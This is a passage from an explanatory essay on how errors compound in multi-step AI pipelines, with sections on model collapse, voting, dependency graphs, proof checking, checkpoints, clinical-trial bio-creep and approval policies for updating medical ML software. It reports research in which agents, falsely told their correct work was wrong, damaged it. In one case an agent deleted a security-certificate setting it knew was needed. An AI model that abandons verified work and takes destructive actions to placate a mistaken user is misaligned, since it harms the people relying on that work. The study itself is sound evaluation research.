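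The same approach works for edits if the team keeps the original document and a list of requested changes. To produce revision 40, the model applies all forty changes to the original, so the result is one step from the original instead of forty. But making forty changes at once is harder than making one, and the model has to process the original every time. A less demanding option is to continue from the latest version and show the model the facts from the original alongside it, as Serval did with reminders of the true count.

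Errors in the source remain, and a model may misread the same sentence every time it returns to the source, but that error does not grow with each revision.

### Keeping the original training data

Developers face a similar choice when they train models on text that earlier models wrote. In each round, they can replace the old data with the new output or add the new output to all the earlier data, including the original human data.

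In a simple case, each "model" is only an estimate of an average. The first round averages *n* real measurements with standard deviation σ, so its error has variance σ²/*n*. The model then generates *n* new measurements scattered around its estimate, and the next round averages those.

If the new data replace the old, each round keeps the previous error and adds an independent one of the same size. After *t* rounds the variance is *t*σ²/*n*, which is the random growth described earlier. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only one of *t* equal batches, so its error counts for 1/*t* as much. The variance is then

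(σ²/*n*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value. After 100 rounds, replacement has multiplied the variance by 100 and accumulation by 1.63, even though real data make up only 1% of the accumulated pool.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved the same contrast for linear regression in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) and observed it in experiments with language models. The drawback of accumulating data is that the training set grows every round. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues limited each round to a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, and performance declined again, but slowly.

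### Changing only the named parts

The editing tools that Simon Willison described and notes stored as separate entries both let the model make a change without rewriting material that nobody asked it to change. This benefit accumulates over many edits.

Suppose a contract has 200 clauses, and the model damages one in every 1,000 clauses it writes out. Over forty edits, rewriting the whole contract each time would damage about eight clauses, while rewriting a single clause each time would damage 0.04 on average.

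This protection can create inconsistencies when a change in one place requires a change elsewhere. If an edit redefines "delivery date" in clause 3 but leaves clause 90 unchanged, the contract may contradict itself.

The list of permitted parts can also be wrong. *Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) analyses 147 incidents in a system that writes and repairs software and rejects changes to files outside a declared list. In one incident, the system had misdiagnosed a fault and left the faulty file off the list, so the agent could neither read nor change it. The agent used 107 turns without making an accepted change. The system now lets an agent change a file after refusing it twice, on the assumption that the diagnosis may be wrong.

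### Recomputing only what depends on a change

Someone still has to work out which other results an edit affects. In what Rosen and Rosen call execution lineage, a dependency graph records this in advance. Each step declares which earlier results it may use and saves its own result. The system calculates an identifier for that result from the step's instructions, its inputs and the identifiers of the results it depends on. If the identifier is unchanged, the system reuses the saved result exactly. Otherwise it runs the step again, along with any steps that depend on it.

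When a step in the graph runs again, it works from its inputs, not from its own previous output. In principle, drift therefore depends on the depth of the graph instead of the number of revisions. In a graph five steps deep, the final document is never more than five steps from the sources, even after a hundred revisions. In a loop that keeps rewriting its last version, the hundredth revision has been through a hundred rewrites.

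Rosen and Rosen tested the approach in May 2026 on a memo about expanding a health system's video appointments, using two updates. One concerned staff recruitment, which was irrelevant to the memo, so the correct response was to leave the memo unchanged. The other added a requirement to the criteria behind the recommendation that the expansion be budget-neutral in its first year and include controls on use. They used GPT-5.2, with three runs for each entry in the table.

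| | Ordinary loop | Loop told what had changed | Dependency graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant update: memo left unchanged | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Irrelevant update: unrelated material added | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Irrelevant update: time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Relevant update: new condition in memo | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Relevant update: memo consistent with the work behind it (0 to 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
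| Relevant update: time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

The perfect scores in the last column are unsurprising, because only that system received the graph, and a correct graph prevents a rewrite after an irrelevant update. The loops' results are more informative, because they show that telling the model which source had changed didn't stop it from rewriting the memo or importing the recruitment material. After the relevant update, a reader who saw only the memo would have judged all three systems successful, even though the loops' memos didn't match the work behind them.

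The experiments did not measure accumulation over many revisions, so the argument about depth remains untested. The graph must also be correct, because the system will keep using an outdated result if a dependency is missing. The system also reuses saved results whether or not they are correct.

### Why does voting on tiny steps work?

A dependency graph limits where errors travel but doesn't make any single step more accurate. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, improved accuracy by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and voting on each one. Their system, MAKER, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

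Each call to the model returns one move and the resulting position of the disks. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no other history, so it never includes a long record of the model's own mistakes. MAKER samples answers to the same step until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other.

To see why this helps, suppose each vote is independent and is right with probability *p*, and that there is only one wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The original has *k* more right votes than its mirror image, so it is (*p*/(1−*p*))ᵏ times as likely. This holds for every such pair, so the odds that the right answer wins are

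(*p*/(1−*p*))ᵏ to 1.

At 99% accuracy, the odds for a single vote are 99 to 1, and each extra vote of required lead multiplies them by 99.

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance of a wrong decision at one step | Chance of no errors in 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

A lead of four takes about 4.1 votes per step on average, so near-certain success takes roughly four times as much computation as a single attempt, which would almost certainly fail. The odds of a correct result at each step grow exponentially with the lead, *k*, so the lead needed grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

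The steps have to be small because answers to the same long step rarely match. At 99% accuracy per move, a model that plans 100 moves in one answer gets them all right 37% of the time. With 1,000 moves, it gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts.

In the real run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini with a lead of three and completed the puzzle without an error. They discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens instead of repairing them. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were around 90% accurate, compared with roughly 99.9% for shorter ones.

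Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the Tower of Hanoi. The prompt also supplied the strategy, so the run shows that voting can make a model carry out a known plan reliably, but it does not show that voting helps a model find a good plan.

### Where does voting fail?

The calculation depends on the right answer being the most likely one at every step. An average accuracy of 99% isn't enough if the model consistently misunderstands a few steps. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at one step, the right answer wins 40% of the time with a single vote, 23% with a required lead of three votes and 12% with a required lead of five. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves more generally that if any wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the right answer's chance of winning approaches zero as votes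 are added.

MAKER came close to this problem at step 10,241, which took 18 votes to decide. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model confused the bottom disk on a peg with the top one. Both answers made the same illegal move but recorded different positions afterwards, so they counted as separate candidates and split the votes for that move.

Using different models doesn't necessarily make errors independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases on average. According to *Odds Law* (2026), if errors have a correlation of γ, *n* voters are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)γ) independent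 ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are therefore equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Voting also needs answers that can match. Two correct programs may differ on every line, so correct votes can split among them. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting among five samples raised scores on short programming tasks by only 2 points. On the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, voting lowered the score from 70.0% to 56.7%, which *DIANOIA* attributes to problems the model usually got wrong. However, that drop is only four of the contest's 30 problems.

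An unclear or mistaken subtask is harder to detect by voting, because voters may agree on the answer to the wrong question. In the previous section's example, GPT-5 told its helper to find the release year of a song instead of a novel. A hundred helpers given the same instruction could all have voted for 2015.

Splitting work more finely can also move errors to the step that combines the results. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) divided the same five-part tax calculation among different numbers of agents. One agent was right in 72% of runs, two or three agents in 83%, and five in 77%. With five agents, 39 of the 46 failed runs first went wrong in the final part, which combines the earlier results. The study used only 40 cases, and none of the main differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the best number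 of agents is uncertain.

### Testing each handover

A deterministic test always gives the same result for the same input. It can catch errors that all the models share, provided it checks against something other than the models' outputs.

If a step is right with probability *p*, and testing and repair fix a share *q* of its errors, its accuracy rises to *p* + (1−*p*)*q*. With *p* = 99% and *q* = 90%, accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%, which allows ten times as many steps at the same chance of success. The early gates in Singh and Pawar's experiment removed so many false figures because the program that ran them had the correct values.

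Many tests check only the form of an output. In Santos's tax calculation, each record had to have the right format, cite a rule and be consistent with that rule. When an agent timed out, the system detected the missing record and tried again, with little or no loss of accuracy. But when Santos inserted a false record in the right format with a plausible citation, accuracy fell in every configuration, and it fell most where the work was split most finely.

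When a test covers several steps at once, a pass means that all of them are sound, but a failure may not reveal which one is at fault. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, show how overlapping tests can help find the faulty step. In their example, the third step of a four-step proof contains an arithmetic slip. Two tests that include this step fail and another that leaves it out passes, which narrows the search. The theory assumes that a test may give no answer but never a wrong one, and it does not cover confidently wrong messages or correlated failures.

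### What does a machine-checked proof guarantee?

Mathematics comes closest to satisfying that assumption. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every line follows from the axioms and from results it has already accepted. Later work can use an accepted lemma without inheriting any doubt about its proof.

In September 2026, AI agents from Anthropic completed the first machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof took 11 days and required 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the agents' platform. In TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says such results are now "robust enough to be built upon".

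Checking also lets many agents work in parallel without passing errors to each other. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes a second attempt to reconstruct the proof of Fermat's theorem, which 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours. For the hardest part, about 750 of them built a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. A result counted only after the proof checker Lean had verified it.

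Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement in the file, not whether that statement is the one people intended. Suppose someone defines a class of objects so strictly that nothing belongs to it. Any claim about all members of the class is then true, so Lean will accept a proof of it, including every lemma, even though the final theorem applies to no object.

People therefore have to confirm the statement, or it has to match a trusted reference. Anthropic gave the 1,000 agents the 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem. For the September proof, a program compared the final statement with the version of Fermat's theorem already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*. Lean's public leaderboard of proof problems similarly requires careful review of new problem statements but only an automatic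 check of solutions.

Checking that formal statements have their intended meaning is easier for one famous theorem than for a whole library. If the theorem's final statement is right and its proof passes the checker, a badly worded intermediate lemma doesn't affect the theorem, though it could mislead someone who reuses the lemma. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math's agents have translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of checked code. Others will build on the definitions in that code, so each one has to mean what mathematicians intend.

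The checker can also have faults. Mereja mentions a bug in Lean's kernel that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in the summer of 2026. For most pipelines, the larger obstacle is that nobody can write down in advance exactly which requirements a good memo or a fair contract must satisfy.

### Restoring the last verified state

When a test fails, the pipeline can go back to the last version that passed instead of trying to repair the bad one. This limits the damage to whatever the test misses, but the pipeline loses the work done since that version was saved.

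How often a pipeline should save depends on its error rate. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error, each test catches every error, and the pipeline repeats the whole block of steps since the last passed test when a test fails. With a test every 10 steps, the pipeline runs about 11 steps for every 10 it keeps. With a test every 100 steps, it runs about 273 steps for every 100 it keeps. With a test every 300 steps, it needs about 20 attempts to complete each block.

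Restoring the conversation as well as the artefact helps limit drift. If the failed attempt stays in the agent's history, the model may continue the pattern of errors, as Sinha and colleagues found.

A saved state is only as reliable as the test it passed. Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, kept a permanent log of each agent's session outside the program that ran it. They caused a fault in each of 197 tasks. A conventional system lost every session, while theirs rebuilt all of them from the log. The log lets sessions recover from crashes, but if it contains a wrong figure, the rebuilt session will contain it too.

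Restoring a saved workspace also doesn't undo effects outside it. Shaikh and colleagues describe an incident in which a software component recorded events in a log outside the workspace. Events from earlier attempts stayed in the log, so a test that expected one event found three and failed regardless of whether the component's code was correct. Sent emails, payments and database changes can cause the same kind of problem.

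When an agent restarts from a restored state, its model may take different actions the second time. Shaikh and colleagues' system therefore sets aside a test result if the same test gives different results on identical files in the same environment.

### When correction damages sound work

A step that corrects errors can also introduce them. Suppose a share *x* of the items in an artefact are wrong. A reviewer fixes a share *r* of the wrong items and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Afterwards, the share of wrong items is

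*x*(1−*r*) + (1−*x*)*f*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 80% of the wrong items in a draft (*r*) and introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones (*f*). A draft with 10% of its items wrong improves to 3.8%, but one with only 1% wrong worsens to about 2.2%. Repeating the review moves both error rates towards *f*/(*f*+*r*), or about 2.4%, so extra rounds can't bring the error rate below that level.

Agents can do a lot of damage to their work when someone wrongly blames it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which the work was verifiably correct before the false accusation. The agent could find supporting evidence in its files, but not the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for more information.

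In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting for a fault. An agent recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections and that no replacement was available, but deleted it anyway. All 60 test connections succeeded before the change, and none succeeded afterwards.

Of 14 recent models tested in the Claude Code harness, the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged work in 60% of its runs. When stronger models damaged work, they had often already found the evidence in its favour, so showing an agent the evidence may not be enough to prevent this. Agents damaged work they had just finished more often than inherited work that came with saved evidence.

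A gate in the harness reduced the damage by 74%. But every accusation in the benchmark is false, so an agent that refused all corrections would cause no damage. To judge such a gate, a team would also need to know how many justified corrections it blocks.

Accurate fault reports matter for the same reason. In the system that Shaikh and colleagues studied, a fault in two components once triggered repairs to five, and the repairs broke working code in the other three. The system had selected every component connected with the failed test scenario instead of only the faulty ones.

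Tests can do harm even when nobody changes the code. Shaikh and colleagues count 12 incidents in which a check or restriction blocked correct work, and each ended with the component failing or the repair budget running out. One check rejected a standard coding pattern 16 times across four services. The researchers diagnosed their own system and recorded the incidents that seemed worth writing down, so the count is weak evidence of how common such failures are elsewhere. Their remedy is easy to copy. At every start, the system runs 13 of its checks on work already known to be correct, and it does not start if any check rejects that work.

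## Should a candidate be compared with the last version or the original?

A team may accept a slightly worse version of a pipeline because it costs less or answers faster. Drug researchers have made similar trades for decades, and their work shows what can happen when each accepted version becomes the standard for the next. Statisticians have since applied the same ideas to updates of medical AI.

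### How does a non-inferiority trial work?

Once a disease has an effective treatment, it may be unethical to give some patients in a trial a placebo, so researchers compare a new treatment with the existing one. The new treatment doesn't have to work better if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take. A non-inferiority trial tests whether it is worse by more than an agreed amount, the non-inferiority margin. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim et al., 2020) describes the margin as the loss of effectiveness that people will accept in exchange for the other benefits.

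Suppose the standard drug cures 80% of patients and the margin is 5 percentage points. A trial estimates that the new drug cures 79%, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −4 to +2 points. The new drug passes because even the worst value in the interval is within the margin. If a smaller trial produced the same estimate with an interval from −7 to +5 points, the drug would fail because the trial could not rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

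Sloppy work in an ordinary trial usually makes it harder to show that a new treatment is better, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help the new treatment pass by making the two groups look more alike. According to Mo and colleagues, if 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A software test that is too easy has a similar effect. If good and bad versions both score 98%, almost any candidate will look non-inferior.

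### How does bio-creep arise?

Suppose a new drug passes a trial if its cure rate is no more than 5 points below that of the standard drug. Drug A, the standard, cures 80% of patients. Drug B cures 76%, so it passes and becomes the new standard. Drug C then passes against B with 72%, and drug D passes against C with 68%. D is 12 points worse than A, but no trial has compared the two.

Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026), in *A victim of its own progress*, see this as a real risk for drugs that prevent migraine, because several similar drugs are already on the market. They advise basing the margin at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. Medical devices are a closer parallel to software releases. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about coronary stents and heart valves if researchers test each generation only against the one before.

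Losses still accumulate when the margin is a percentage. For example, researchers may require a new drug to keep at least half of the standard drug's effect. If each new standard only just meets that requirement, three replacements leave one eighth of the original effect.

*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) used this 50% rule to simulate series of 11 trials. The first trial compared a drug with a placebo, and each later trial compared a new drug with the approved drug that had the highest estimated effect. As long as each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, bio-creep was rare. Even in the worst setting, only 6% of the series led to approval of an ineffective drug, and in most settings with larger trials none did.

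One likely reason is that a drug has to look good to pass a strict test on limited data. Everson-Stewart and Emerson give the example of pemetrexed, a lung cancer drug that researchers compared with docetaxel. The estimates were so uncertain that, under the 50% rule, pemetrexed would have had to look about 1% better than docetaxel to count as non-inferior.

Bio-creep became more common when the share of patients who could benefit from the drugs fell steadily from trial to trial. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16% of series, and in up to 48% when the analysis also ignored the uncertainty about the standard drug's effect.

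In the basic simulation, the quality of new drugs didn't depend on the current standard. Everson-Stewart and Emerson then made each new drug, on average, slightly weaker than the current standard. In one setting, where a shrinking share of patients could benefit, this raised the proportion of series in which an ineffective drug was approved from zero to 23%, even with the correct analysis. This change is especially relevant to AI pipelines because they usually make a candidate by editing the incumbent, so each candidate also starts from the current standard, including any quality already lost.

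The first measurement mattered too. Series that later approved an ineffective drug had typically begun with a trial that overestimated the first drug's effect.

### Has bio-creep happened in practice?

Studies of real trials have found little sign of a general decline. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010), in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, combined 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. The average relative risk was 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.978 to 1.010). A value of 1 means the new and old treatments work equally well, and a value below 1 favours the new one. The typical margin allowed a relative risk of up to 1.31, a much larger loss than occurred on average.

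Researchers may be less likely to publish trials in which the new treatment did badly. To reduce this bias, Beryl and Vach selected trials from a public register, whether or not a journal had published them (*Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, 2011). They found results for 63 of the 74 completed trials that met their criteria. On average, the new treatments did slightly better than the old ones, and Beryl and Vach concluded that bio-creep was "not imminent, at least on average".

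Later work from the same group is less reassuring, though it simulates what could happen rather than reporting what did. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) simulated how much protection the margins in 174 trials would give. Assuming that 69% of the new treatments entering trials were worse than the standard, a treatment that passed a typical trial had a 56% chance of being worse. If only half of the treatments entering trials were worse, the average chance fell to 36%. Gladstone and Vach acknowledge that the evidence may favour this milder assumption, but warn that individual medical fields could do worse than the average.

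A large, systematic loss across medicine therefore looks unlikely. But these studies average the results of separate trials and don't follow a chain in which each new treatment replaced the last. They also can't show how a process with far more frequent replacements would behave, such as an agent that rewrites its instructions every night.

### What counts as an acceptable update?

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied bio-creep in medical software. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration approved only software that would not change after approval, but it had proposed letting companies make updates under a plan agreed in advance. The proposal didn't specify how to decide which updates to accept under such a plan.

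Medical tests usually have at least two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. A company might want to improve one at a small cost to the other, so Feng and colleagues call an update acceptable if it is

- no more than the margin worse on any measure, and
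- better on at least one.

In symbols, if *m*ₖ is the score on measure *k* and εₖ is the margin for that measure, replacing version *f* with version *g* is acceptable if

*m*ₖ(*g*) ≥ *m*ₖ(*f*) − εₖ for every *k*, and *m*ₖ(*g*) > *m*ₖ(*f*) for at least one *k*.

This definition seems sensible for a single update, but two acceptable updates in a row can add up to an unacceptable one. Two versions can also be acceptable replacements for each other. Suppose the margin is 0.05, version A scores 0.80 on both measures, and version B scores 0.78 on one and 0.81 on the other. A company could switch between A and B indefinitely, with every switch counted as acceptable.

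### Twenty acceptable updates that make both measures worse

Feng and colleagues used this weakness to build a series of declining versions. The margin is 0.05. Each proposal loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, with the losses alternating between the two measures. The table applies this pattern to a test on which both measures start at 0.80, assuming that the scores are exact and every update goes into service.

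| Update | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the last version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 | Yes | No |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 | Yes | No |
| 10 | 0.7375 | 0.7375 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 | Yes | No |

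Both measures fall by 0.0125 every two updates, so after twenty updates each has fallen by 0.125, or two and a half times the margin. Yet each new version is better than its predecessor on one measure and within the margin on the other.

Comparing with the original stops this at the second update, because that version is still within the margin but isn't better than the original on either measure. Without the rule that an update must improve something, the comparison would first have blocked a version in this series at the seventh update.

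An honest company could produce such a series. Feng and colleagues suggest it might be trying to make the software simpler or cheaper, or might keep fitting new versions too closely to its training data.

### Five ways to decide on an update

Feng and colleagues compared five policies for updates, along with a policy of never updating:

- Approve everything.
- Test each candidate against the last approved version.
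- Test each candidate against the original.
- Test each candidate against all approved versions, with a limited error budget.
- Do the same, but also keep a separate benchmark that only a superior version can replace.

The last two policies need an error budget because a bad candidate sometimes passes a test by luck. If a team tests 100 bad candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. Feng and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. An approval is bad if the candidate is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version.

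Testing each candidate uses part of the budget, which becomes available again once the tests are old enough. If 15 candidates shared the budget equally, each would have to pass tests with an error rate of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under the simpler policies. The stricter standard makes bad approvals rarer, but good candidates need more data to pass.

A candidate is tested against the oldest approved version first and then against each later one, and testing stops at the first failure. Because a candidate must pass every test, adding more tests doesn't make a wrong approval more likely. The tests use only data collected after the company proposes the candidate, so the company can't have fitted the candidate to those data.

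### Why keep a separate benchmark?

The limit on bad approvals can be too strict for a company that regularly makes real improvements. The fifth policy therefore separates the approved version from the benchmark. Doctors use the approved version, which must be acceptable but may be slightly worse on some measures. The benchmark records proven progress, so a version can replace it only if it is better on at least one measure and not even slightly worse on any other.

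Each new benchmark increases the error budget. Instead of limiting the number of bad approvals, the policy limits

bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

within the window. With a limit of 0.2, the policy allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals if there are no new benchmarks, 0.4 if there is one and 0.6 if there are two.

Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could get as many approvals as it wanted by switching between versions A and B above. Neither version could replace the other as the benchmark, because each is worse than the other on one measure.

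The reference in Lonkar's proposal limits how far candidates may fall on protected capabilities. The benchmark in Feng and colleagues' policy instead mainly determines how much risk the company may take, and candidates still undergo the same tests against approved versions.

### Which policy worked best?

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 0.05. The table shows the average specificity of the approved version over the whole simulation. Sensitivity followed much the same pattern.

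| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates alternately improve and decline | Model retrained on more and more data | Every candidate much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | Not reported | 0.762 | 0.928 | 0.790 |
| Test against last approved version | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| Test against original | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.884 | 0.778 |
| Test against all approved versions | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
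| Separate benchmark | 0.784 | 0.786 | 0.858 | 0.757 |
| Never update | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |

The first column uses the declining series described above. Testing against the last approved version let about nine updates through in 200 rounds. Specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. The other three testing policies each approved about one update on average, and both measures stayed above 0.77. Testing against the original worked almost as well here as the two more complicated policies.

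The two simple comparisons rank in the opposite order in the second column, where candidates improved for the first 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. Testing against the original had the lowest average of the four testing policies, barely above approving everything. It approved about 42 updates in 100 rounds and ended with a specificity of 0.749, compared with 0.801 for testing against the last approved version.

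Comparing candidates with the original gave little protection here because later versions were so much better. Suppose a test's scores on two measures both start at 0.70 and improve to 0.80. A candidate that scores 0.71 on one and 0.66 on the other is still acceptable compared with the original, even though it loses most of the progress on the first measure and falls below the starting score on the second.

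Testing against the last approved version had the highest average in this simulation, but its lead over the two error-budget policies was only 0.004. Feng and colleagues attribute the lead to its less demanding tests, which approve good candidates sooner. This policy may also have avoided bio-creep because the declining candidates had no offsetting improvement, whereas every candidate in the first simulation was better than its predecessor on one measure.

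In the last two columns, most candidates were good, so approving everything worked best and caution only delayed improvements. All the policies that allowed updates ended at nearly the same accuracy, because even the slowest policy eventually approved a much better version. The strict policies had lower averages because doctors would have used the older versions for longer.

### What does each comparison protect?

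Comparing a candidate with the last approved version protects users from a sudden loss but not from a series of small trade-offs. A comparison with the original protects them only from a drop below the starting level, and that protection becomes less useful as the system improves.

Testing against every approved version protects later gains as well, because a candidate has to stay within the margin of the best approved score on each measure. But the team has to keep all those versions in working order, run more tests and wait longer for improvements. A policy that controlled errors indefinitely would be slower still. If the error budget were never replenished, it would eventually run out, and no new version could pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could instead do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

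A separate benchmark is most useful when a team wants to put a version into service without treating it as progress, as with the faster but less accurate support agent described earlier. In the simulations, the benchmark added little to the average results, except for a small gain when every candidate was much better. It mainly let a company that kept proving real improvements move faster.

### What if the population changes?

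All these policies assume that a version that is better today will still be better tomorrow. Feng and colleagues tested this by making accuracy rise and fall over time. Every candidate was worse than the approved version on average. The policy of testing against all approved versions still worked when the candidate was also worse at every moment, but it approved bad updates when the candidate was sometimes better. Specificity then ended at 0.632, compared with 0.772 for the version that never changed.

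*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this problem with a policy that learns how readily to approve updates. It runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to approving nothing, and gives more weight to those whose chosen versions have recently made fewer errors. The software can also abstain from a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. In a hospital, for example, a doctor might then have to assess the case without the software's help.

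After each round, the policy multiplies a strategy's weight by

*e*^(−λ × loss)

and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. The learning rate, λ, determines how quickly the policy changes its mind. In Feng's simulations it averaged about 1.6. Suppose two strategies start with equal weights, and one has a loss of 0.1 per round while the other has a loss of 0.3. After ten rounds, the better strategy has about 96% of the weight.

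Feng compared this policy with four fixed strategies in four simulated settings, and no fixed strategy was best in all of them. Repeated statistical tests, which compared candidates with the penalty for abstaining, did well when the population was stable but poorly when it shifted with each approved update. A strategy designed for constant change had the opposite problem. When the learning policy could choose from 12 strategies, it matched or beat the best fixed strategy in every setting. It abstained more often when the population kept shifting and less often when the data were stable and the candidates good.

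The penalty for abstaining acts as a fixed reference that doesn't depend on any earlier version. Feng proved that, with suitable settings, the policy's average loss stays within a margin of that penalty, even if the candidates are bad. The proof requires a known limit on how much the population can change between rounds.

The results on real data were less dramatic. Feng used ten years of intensive-care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, while repeated tests and the learning policy both averaged about 0.08. Feng considers blind approval too risky in practice, because nothing would stop a bad update.

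In another experiment, models predicted the star ratings of Yelp reviews from their text. The average error of a model that never changed rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars over about a decade. Repeated tests worked best, and the learning policy did almost as well.

An AI pipeline that edits contracts could abstain by leaving a clause unchanged and sending it to a lawyer. The policy would also need correct answers for a new sample of cases in every round, and these are harder to get for a contract than for a star rating.

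## What evidence shows that a candidate is really better?

The scores used to compare a candidate with a reference version vary even when neither version has changed. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, using an agent that comes with a public benchmark of financial research questions. They ran the unchanged agent seven times on the same 18 questions, and a language model marked its answers against 149 criteria. The agent met between 105 and 123 of them, depending on the run.

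Galeone and colleagues then used an optimisation program to improve the agent. In each round, the program read records of the agent's work, made one change, ran the 18 questions once and compared the result with the previous version. When the goal was accuracy, it kept any change that raised the pass rate by at least one percentage point, which took only two more passed criteria, without raising costs by more than half. The seven runs of the unchanged agent can be paired in 42 ways, with one run as the old version and another as the new. In 19 of these pairs, the program would have kept the "new" version. A change that did nothing would therefore have had about a 45% chance of being adopted.

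The program adopted two additions to the agent's instructions. The first raised the score from 109 to 116, a difference that also occurred between two runs of the unchanged agent. The second added rules for interpreting ambiguous financial terms and raised the score to 130, higher than any unchanged run. The program also made a separate attempt to cut costs. Galeone and colleagues tested the final version from each attempt on nine held-out questions, which had not been used to choose the changes.

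| Goal | Result on the 18 development questions | Result on the 9 held-out questions | 95% interval for the held-out result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 14 points higher | 1.5 points higher | 5.3 lower to 7.2 higher |
| Cost | 33% of the original | 34% of the original | 22% to 58% |

Some of the 14-point gain came from an unlucky starting run. The seven unchanged runs averaged about 115 criteria, and the gain over that average is about 10 points. The next two candidates kept the new rules and each added another instruction, but they scored only 113 and 117. On one question, the rules had appeared to raise the score from three criteria to eight, but both of these candidates scored three again.

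The cost saving was convincing because it was much larger than the noise. The unchanged agent's bill had fallen by at most 17% from one run to the next. Most of the saving came from using a cheaper model to read company filings.

It is less clear whether the cheaper agent is as accurate. It scored 3.7 points lower on the held-out questions, with an interval from 8.9 points lower to 1.1 higher. Galeone and colleagues describe this as within noise, but the agent would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points, because the interval includes larger losses. Nine questions are also too few to rule out a real accuracy gain of several points in the other version.

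### Why does the best score exaggerate the gain?

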